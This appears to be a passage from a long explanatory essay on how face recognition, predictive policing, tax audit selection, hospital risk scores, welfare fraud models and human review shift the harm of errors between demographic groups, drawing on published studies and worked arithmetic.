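Even an accurate count of the crowd would not show whether the software is biased, because false matches also depend on who is on the watchlist. A false match pairs a person in front of the camera with a different person on the list, and the two usually belong to the same group, as they do in searches of custody photographs. The High Court of Justice records that Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom police stopped near London Bridge in February 2024, had been matched to his own brother. *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021), a survey of expert opinion, points out that a group with more photographs on the list therefore suffers more false matches.

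Suppose, to simplify, that false matches occur only within groups and that the software is equally accurate for everyone. A group's false alerts are then proportional to its share of the crowd multiplied by its share of the watchlist. If a group makes up 13.5% of both, its product is 0.135 × 0.135, or about 0.018, while the product for everyone else is 0.865 × 0.865, or about 0.748. The group gets about 2% of the false alerts, far less than its share of the crowd, because the software compares each of its members with few people who look like them.

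If the deployer moves the cameras and changes the watchlist so that the group makes up 40% of the crowd and 60% of the watchlist, the products become 0.4 × 0.6 for the group and 0.6 × 0.4 for everyone else. These are equal, so the group's share of false alerts rises from 2% to 50%, even though the software has no bias. If the software also makes four times as many false matches per comparison for this group, its share rises to 80%, the figure in London.

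The same calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning a group's share divided by everyone else's:

> Odds that a false alert concerns the group = its odds in the crowd × its odds on the watchlist × the ratio of the model's error rates

In the last example this is 2/3 × 3/2 × 4 = 4, a ratio of 4 to 1, so eight out of every ten false alerts are for Black people. Many other combinations give the same result. If the crowd is 40% Black and the software is unbiased, the watchlist would have to be about 86% Black. If the crowd and the watchlist are both 50% Black, the software would have to make four times as many errors on Black people as on everyone else. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the eight alerts alone, so the police could be right that their software treats groups equally, even though Black Londoners run a much higher risk of a false alert.

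The simplification makes only a small difference. If false matches between groups happen a tenth as often as those within a group, the first example gives 4% instead of 2%, and the second gives 48% instead of 50%. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) examined this "watchlist imbalance effect" with a model and with tests on real face data. It found that the mix of groups on the watchlist strongly affects how fairly false matches are distributed, even when the software is fair at comparing one pair of faces at a time. It suggests balancing the list with synthetic faces or adjusting the threshold for each group. Adding synthetic faces would equalise errors partly by creating more of them, since a longer list produces more false matches.

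Who is on London's watchlists therefore matters as much as where the cameras are. In a later report, summarised in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett asks the police to publish assessments of both. The force plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Tourists and commuters will probably make up more of the crowd there than in Croydon. If the police use similar watchlists and the same threshold in both places, comparing false alerts would help to show how much the crowd contributes to them.

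### Who the police search for

In searches of stored custody photographs, the police have no crowd to scan, and exposure depends on whose pictures they submit. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for the Police National Database software to see how much this matters. It took the searches for people who had no photograph in the database and asked who the top-ranked wrong candidates would be if police searched equally for each group, in proportion to the population, or in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, the wrong candidates divide as follows:

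| Group | Equal searches | Searches in line with population | Searches in line with arrests | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Asian men | 19% | 15% | 27% | 7% |
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Black men | 12% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| White women | 8% | 33% | 14% | 13% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 29% | 69% |

Changing only the mix of searches cuts Black women's share of the wrong candidates from 37% to 9% and raises white men's from 4% to 29%. It also cuts the proportion of these searches that return anyone from 34% to 13%, because police arrest many white men and the software rarely returns a false match for them. The laboratory concludes that the demographics of the people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

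That is true of how the wrong candidates divide between groups, but the last two columns of the table still show a strong effect of the software. Black women account for 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of arrests but only 29% of the wrong candidates. With no threshold, an arrest-like mix of searches gives Black women 4% of the wrong candidates and white men 47%. The choice of searches can reduce the number of Black women whom the software wrongly returns, but a search for a Black woman is still far more likely to go wrong than a search for a white man.

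The test database held the same number of photographs of each group, so the table also shows the relative risk to an average person in each group. If police search for each group in proportion to its arrests, a white man in the database is about three times as likely as a Black woman to be the top wrong candidate. The software is much more accurate for white men, but police search for them much more often. These figures use national arrests, and a force that arrested and searched for a larger proportion of Black people would expose them to more errors. Black people are also overrepresented in custody databases compared with the population. In the laboratory's figures, they make up about 10% of arrests and 4% of residents.

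When police officers scan faces with a phone, each officer decides who is exposed to errors. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*, gives figures that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force. South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, and two of the children were under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those the officers selected, but about 7% of residents and 11% of people arrested in the area.

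Ethnic minority residents were about four times as likely as white residents to be scanned. Relative to arrests, they were scanned about two and a half times as often. If officers had chosen people in proportion to arrests, they would have scanned about 30 people from ethnic minorities instead of about 65, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Even if the software were equally accurate for both groups and the database were balanced, ethnic minority residents would be about four times as likely to be falsely matched.

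Neither benchmark fits well, because officers mainly use these scans to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are. Some of the people they scanned were missing, at risk of harming themselves, or dead. If ethnic minority residents were more often unable to prove their identity, they could make up a larger share of the scans even if officers treated everyone the same. To check this, the force would have to record the encounters in which officers could have scanned someone but did not. The force has acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and says it is reviewing its approach. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are now also trying the scans on London's streets.

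### When police records choose the place

Using crime data to choose where to deploy a system is only as fair as the data. Police learn about some crimes because a victim reports them and about others because an officer saw them. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more, they see and record more crimes there, and the records then seem to justify the patrols.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population of the city to estimate where people used drugs, and found that use was spread fairly evenly. But police records of drug crime were concentrated in a few largely non-white, low-income areas. Given those records, the algorithm, published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, would have sent officers mostly to the same areas.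 As a result, Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar rates of drug use.

They also simulated what happens if officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. The algorithm's estimates of crime in those places rose steadily. Drug offences are close to a worst case, though, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. Forces mostly used PredPol for burglary and car theft, which people do report.

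Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explain the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, A or B, and the number of balls of that colour represents the crime on record there. Every day the police draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and patrol that neighbourhood. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, and if not, they leave the urn as it was.

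Let *p* be the share of A balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in A and in B. The police add an A ball with probability *p*λ_A and a B ball with probability (1 − *p*)λ_B. The ratio of new A records to new B records is therefore

> [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [λ_A/λ_B],

which is the ratio of past records multiplied by the ratio of actual crime rates.

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the second factor is 1, and nothing pulls the records towards an even split. If there are six A balls and four B balls at the start, A's expected share of patrols stays at 60%. Each run settles at its own level, which is below 45% or above 75% in about a third of runs. If A has twice as much crime as B, a fair allocation might send two thirds of patrols to A. But if each starts with ten balls, A will have roughly 1,000 by the time B has 100, or 91% of the total, and A's share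 will keep growing towards 100%.

Ensign and colleagues propose counting discoveries less in the places that police visit more. When police discover a crime in A, they add a ball with probability 1 − *p*, and when they discover one in B, they add a ball with probability *p*. New A balls then arrive at rate *p*(1 − *p*)λ_A and new B balls at rate *p*(1 − *p*)λ_B, so the effect of past patrols cancels out and the urn settles at the true ratio of crime rates. Ensign and colleagues find that crimes reported by residents also weaken the loop but do not remove it without such a correction.

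*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment with somewhat more reassuring results. Los Angeles police patrolled places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, with the days assigned at random. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had helped to found the predictive policing company PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison credible. However, the experiment tested only whether the algorithm was worse than the analysts, and both worked from police records. If those records were skewed, both methods could have reproduced the same disparity.

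Face recognition can create the same loop if police treat arrests at the cameras as evidence that they chose the right place. Croydon's earlier deployments were already part of the case for installing fixed cameras there. Police could get a comparison by placing some cameras at random among equally busy streets, or by choosing sites using hospital records of violent injuries, which depend much less on where officers patrol.

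Gunshot sensors raise the same problem. ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on rooftops and lampposts to detect and locate gunfire, then alerts the police. A firework or backfiring car can trigger a false alert only within range of the microphones, and officers may then arrive expecting an armed person. Mehrotra and Scott (2024) analysed a leaked list of sensors for the *Wired* article *Here Are the Secret Locations of ShotSpotter Gunfire Sensors*. They found that about 12 million Americans lived in a neighbourhood with at least one sensor, and that nearly 70% of them were Black or Latino.

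The company says that police choose the areas from records of past shootings. These records are a better basis than drug arrests, because gunshot wounds usually come to official attention regardless of where police patrol. But the alerts can create their own feedback loop. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, found that only about one alert in ten led officers to evidence of a gun crime. The other alerts were not necessarily false, since a shooter may leave no evidence. But some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search people there, so unconfirmed alerts could bring residents under suspicion.

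## How does the choice of what to look for shift harm between groups?

Before setting a threshold, an organisation that ranks people for investigation or help decides what its model will predict, whom to score, and how many cases its staff can handle. Staff capacity often fixes the threshold. If a city scores 30,000 benefit recipients and can investigate 1,000, the threshold is the score of the thousandth person on the list.

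The target is usually a stand-in, because nobody has a record of everyone who cheats or is ill. Records show only whom investigators caught and how much a patient's treatment cost, so they can exaggerate or understate cheating or illness in some groups.

### Which tax errors to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000.

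They first estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black, *b*, from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. One method counts a person with *b* = 0.7 as seven tenths of a Black taxpayer and three tenths of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. A second method fits a straight line to audit rates as *b* rises from 0 to 1 and gives a gap of 1.34 points.

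Both methods are biased, but in directions that the researchers could check. If *D* is the true gap, *Y* is whether the IRS audits a person and *B* is whether that person is Black, then with a large sample

> first estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)]/Var(*B*)
>
> second estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)]/Var(*b*).

The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same *b*, those who are Black face more audits. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b* face more audits, perhaps because they are poorer. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which includes self-reported race, and found that both conditions held.

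Part of the gap comes from the choice of whom to examine. The IRS audits 1.45% of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that tops up low earnings, and 0.31% of those who do not. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. But in the researchers' main breakdown this explains only about a fifth of the gap, and around 70% comes from unequal audit rates among the claimants themselves. (Other ways of dividing the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%.)

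The IRS selects about three quarters of the claimants it audits with an automated program designed to find overclaimed credits, such as a claim for a child who lived elsewhere. To simulate other targets, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. Ordinary audits would not do, because they reveal errors only in the returns that the IRS already suspected. The researchers ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by different targets and each time selected the top 1.45%:

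| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |

Changing the target reverses the disparity and, in this case, affects it several times more than the model's errors do. The gap differs by 3.0 points between the two predictive models, whereas making the credit model perfect would change it by only 0.7 points. These figures come from a simulation because the IRS keeps its own model confidential, but the simulated credit model produces a gap close to the actual one.

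The reversal happens because the two targets pick up different errors. Among EITC claimants, 26.6% of Black taxpayers and 16.3% of others wrongly claim a dependant. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. The EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014, but the tax that someone can avoid by hiding income has no such limit.

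*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that the distribution of tax audits by income changes depending on whether a model predicts the chance of an error or the number of dollars involved. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the racial gap in audits. That gap depends on whether the dollars the model looks for are overclaimed credits or unpaid tax of every kind.

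About nine out of ten audits selected by either predictive model would find some underpayment, so changing the target would hardly change the number that find none. It would change who is audited, and an audit can be costly even for someone who made no mistake. In about two thirds of audits of EITC claimants, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit is over. If the taxpayer does not answer its letters, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even if the person was entitled to the money.

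### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score, the health care algorithm mentioned earlier, with data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

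The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Testing the model only on how well it predicted costs would have revealed little wrong with it.

Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare problems, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. If each chronic condition cost $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,600 in a Black patient, then with a cut-off of $8,000, white patients would qualify with four conditions but Black patients would need five. In the real data, at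 the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, white patients had an average of 3.8 conditions and Black patients had 4.8.

The hospital automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The share would also have risen at every other cut-off above the median, so the hospital could not have solved the problem by moving the threshold.

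The figure of 46.5% overstates what a new target could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The patients selected for illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected for cost. A hospital that switched from cost to illness would therefore find more of its sickest patients but fewer of its most expensive ones.

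The developer chose to predict cost, and the hospital decided to use that prediction to distribute care for the sick and set the percentiles. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the developer's choice reasonable in itself, since these programs are partly meant to save money and the whole industry predicts cost. The hospital probably could not have retrained a commercial model, but it had the records to check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. Such a check does not need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for choosing among prediction targets on the same problem and shows that it can identify the least biased target from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

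The hospital's doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Changing what the algorithm predicted did far more. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped relying on predicted cost alone.

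Giving a model more data does not fix a bad target, and can make its effects worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, take the example of courts that want to predict crime but have data only on arrests. If two men each have four past arrests, but police catch one offence in five where the first lives and one in ten where the second lives, the first has probably committed about 20 offences and the second about 40. A model given their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, and a court that reads this as a prediction of crime will treat him as more dangerous, although he has probably committed fewer offences.

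They prove a general rule for models in which the extra piece of information has a linear effect. If, after accounting for the model's other information, a higher value of the extra piece predicts a higher value of the stand-in but a lower value of the real outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out makes predictions of the real outcome more accurate. But developers rarely have data on the real outcome, so they have to rely on assumptions about how the stand-in relates to it. A developer who adds whatever information improves the test score may be making the system worse at predicting the real outcome.

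### Rotterdam's broad definition of fraud

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Investigators could visit people's homes, and small errors led to cuts in benefits or demands for repayment. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and gave it 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and published its findings with *WIRED* in 2023.

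The model was built to predict "fraud", but the city applied that label to honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Such a model is likely to single out people who struggle with forms or whose circumstances change often. About 21% of recipients the city investigated at random had broken some rule.

Lighthouse Reports tested the model by making two copies of the data that differed in only one respect. When everyone in one copy had poor Dutch and everyone in the other had good Dutch, the model flagged people in the first copy 2.2 times as often. Making everyone a woman instead of a man raised the rate by a quarter. Parents were heavily overrepresented among the high scorers, but having a child made little difference by itself, so most of the effect came from other traits that parents tend to share. The model flagged a hypothetical migrant mother with several of these risk factors over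 five times as often as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

These differences show who received high scores, but not how often the scores were wrong. Lighthouse Reports could not calculate each group's false positive rate because it did not have investigation outcomes by group. Even a perfect model would flag women more often if they broke the rules more often. But the training data make it hard to believe that the scores were that accurate. They included only 52 people under 27, about 0.4% of the total, although young people made up 7% of recipients and age influenced the score more than anything else.

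By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If that means the share of investigations that found a violation rose from 21% to about 32%, the model spared about 105 honest people in every 1,000 investigations. The roughly 685 honest people still investigated were more likely to be young, female or poor at Dutch than if they had been picked at random. So the model could have reduced total harm while increasing harm to those groups.

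Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, attributes this to external auditors, who found that recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could lead to biased results.

### Amsterdam's attempt to correct its model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including sex, age or nationality. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted depended on subjective judgement. Lighthouse Reports persuaded the city to rerun its tests and share the totals for each group.

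The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it measured the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. The false positive rates, which are the shares flagged among people who should not be, were further apart, at 43.9% and 25.9%. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken (39.6% compared with 33.3%), so by that standard the model was unfair to the Dutch. When the share of cases that deserve investigation differs between groups, no realistic model can equalise all these measures at once.

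To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model then had less reason to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble. The correction worked in tests. It did not last in the pilot, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes:

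| Screening method | Dutch or non-Dutch more often wrongly flagged | Men or women more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model had also been nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. The correction removed almost all of that difference but widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

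The pilot also flagged too many people overall, most likely because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city set the threshold at 0.56. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case deserved investigation when half of all cases did, the same score would mean only about a 9% chance when 7% of cases did. A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrongful flags.

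Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Part of it could be chance, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half were from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The applicants may also have differed from those in the tests. That can change the city's measure even if the model's error rates stay the same, because the measure depends on how many people in each group have done nothing wrong. Finally, the investigators who judged the flags may have shared the caseworkers' habits, since the pilot showed the same pattern of bias as the caseworkers did.

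Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, criticises the decision for this reason.

### When a better target helps

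Public agencies can reasonably argue that they should look where they expect to find the most, because investigating at random would put more honest people through the process and recover less money. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* gives reasons why the IRS focuses on the earned income tax credit (EITC): the share of EITC money paid out improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and an examiner can finish the average audit in five hours.

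Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an audit costs about $23 for most returns that claim the credit, but $370 for those with substantial business income. Targeting total underpayment would raise the share of audits that involve such income from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost from about $33 to $345. The average return selected by the model would contain about $10,200 of underpaid tax instead of $6,000. The extra $4,200 far exceeds the extra cost, so the change would pay for itself if the IRS could hire more examiners.

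With a fixed budget, however, the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits and would probably find less money in total, since on these averages the cheap audits uncover about $180 for each dollar of examiners' pay and the expensive ones about $30. Examiners are also scarce, and according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, the number who conduct in-person audits fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019. The IRS could still reduce the disparity without hiring more examiners. Elzayn and colleagues found that it would select fewer Black claimants than it does now if it kept the share of business audits fixed and targeted total underpayment within that limit.

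A better target can improve both accuracy and fairness when the old one is further from the real aim for one group than another, and when the deployer can obtain and act on a better measure at reasonable cost. The hospital met both conditions because it wanted to find the sickest patients and already had their diagnoses. The IRS meets them if it aims to collect unpaid tax and has enough examiners.

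If the IRS's real aim is to stop improper credit payments, however, it would still audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others (2.31% compared with 1.23%) even with a perfect model. To remove that difference, the IRS would have to give credit errors less priority, which Elzayn and colleagues say it is free to do, or Congress would have to change the rules on who can claim a child.

A deployer can also choose a target where mistakes do less harm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would also make mistakes, possibly more in some groups than in others, but a person it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

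## Does human review reduce unequal harm or add to it?

Even with a well-chosen target and threshold, a model will wrongly flag some people, and most deployers rely on staff to catch these mistakes. Staff can reject a false flag or let it through. They can also add errors by acting against someone the model correctly cleared.

For any group, let *f* be the model's false positive rate, *a* the share of false flags that staff uphold, and *u* the share of correctly cleared people against whom staff act anyway. Among people who should be left alone,

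> share wrongly harmed = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 5% of another. If staff reject half of the false flags in both groups, the ratio stays at two to one. If they reject three quarters in the first group and half in the second, both groups end up with a rate of 2.5%. But if they reject half in both and also act against 2% of the people the model cleared in the first group, that group's rate is 6.8%, and the ratio rises to 2.7 to one.

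*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It pushes *a* towards 1, and if staff defer equally for everyone, the model's disparity reaches the people affected unchanged. Selective overrides, by contrast, can create a disparity that the model did not have.

Whether review helps also depends on what it is compared with. Staff using a model may produce a smaller disparity than the model would on its own, but a larger one than they produced before they had the model.

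### Judges who ignored lenient advice

Judges in Kentucky decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must pay money bail to leave jail. They had long had access to a score from 0 to 24 that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone scoring below 14. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used about 142,000 cases to compare the change in bail decisions below that line with the change above it, where judges received no recommendation.

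The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants who did by 9.4 points. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants in that range were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail, although the advice was the same for both groups.

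Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the recommendations would have produced a gap of 3.3 points across all defendants even if judges had followed every one. Judges' discretion nearly tripled that gap, to 9.3 points.

Most of this racial difference arose because judges with a larger share of Black defendants followed the advice less often, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Each additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's caseload was associated with a response to the recommendation that was about 4 points weaker.

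Judges who each treat white and Black defendants alike can still produce a racial disparity as a group, and checking each judge separately for bias would not reveal it. For example, one judge has 950 white and 50 Black defendants with low scores and follows the advice to spare them money bail 60% of the time for both groups. Another has 600 white and 400 Black defendants with low scores and follows it 30% of the time for both. Together, the judges spare 48% of the white defendants and 33% of the Black defendants from money bail.

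The reason the judges differed is less clear. They may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection in more racially mixed places, but the link with the Black share of the caseload is no longer statistically significant once rural and urban counties are separated. The law also required judges to consider the score, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. A revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), accounts for this and still finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Its main sections omit the comparison by race, so the racial figures come from the earlier draft.

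These findings agree with previous work on the same law. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, and that the law did not otherwise change racial disparities in release. Judges also overrode the advice so often that it had little overall effect. If they had followed it every time, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

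### When judges want something other than accurate predictions

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help them choose which to keep out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the scores arrived in 2002, using defendants who were not eligible for a score as a control group. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

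| Change in the probability of incarceration | Actual decisions | Full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, relative to older ones | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white ones | No clear change | +3.7 points |

Judges protected young defendants from most of the effect of the scores. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison. Young people do reoffend more often, so the judges were not correcting the model's mistakes. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and a prediction of reoffending does not measure blame.

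Among defendants in the highest risk category, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Under the half of judges who appeared to respond most to the scores, Black defendants' probability of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by about 17%, both relative to white defendants. The sentencing result is statistically significant, while the incarceration result falls just short. These relative increases occurred partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to disregard a high score when the defendant was white.

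The simulated increase for Black defendants is also uncertain, because it shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if some of the people recommended for release receive a short jail sentence instead. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds that following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall. Virginia's judges therefore kept some young people out of prison but sent more people there in total.

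### Child protection staff who corrected the model

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection agencies, which have to decide within minutes or hours which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be frightening and intrusive for a family that has done nothing wrong.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child welfare call screeners a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that the child will be placed in foster care within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to test for automation bias in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the judges in Kentucky, they also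 seemed equally willing to follow the scores for Black and white children.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed the screeners. If the score had decided every case, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for factors the tool could not account for.

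This shows that staff reduced a disparity that the model would have produced alone, but the county never intended the model to decide alone. A smaller gap in investigations also does not necessarily mean fewer errors. If staff narrowed the gap by leaving some Black children in danger, they reduced one kind of harm by increasing another. Checking this requires knowing what happened to the children afterwards.

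*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Colorado that followed 4,681 children referred to one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to consider new reports. They read the whole allegation aloud, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the scoring tool. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the tool displayed each child's score from 1 to 20. For the others it displayed nothing. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment. After the lookup, the team discussed the case until everyone agreed whether to investigate.

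The score summarised the family's history with social services and did not reflect the new allegation. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which the tool's developers had not used. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, although a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. The share of children with the worst records, the top 1% on the index, fell by 60%, but the researchers had not announced that test in advance.

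Teams achieved this while investigating about 30% of the children, the same share as without the tool, and without shifting their attention to those with the highest scores. The improvement came from their choice of which children not to investigate. Those children later came to less harm than the uninvestigated children in the control group. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's circumstances more often. One explanation is that the score saved them from piecing together the family's past, which left more attention for what had just happened.

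The evidence on disparities is encouraging but weak. The differences in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and everyone else shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to an error in how they used their statistical software.

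The racial gap in investigations changed more. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

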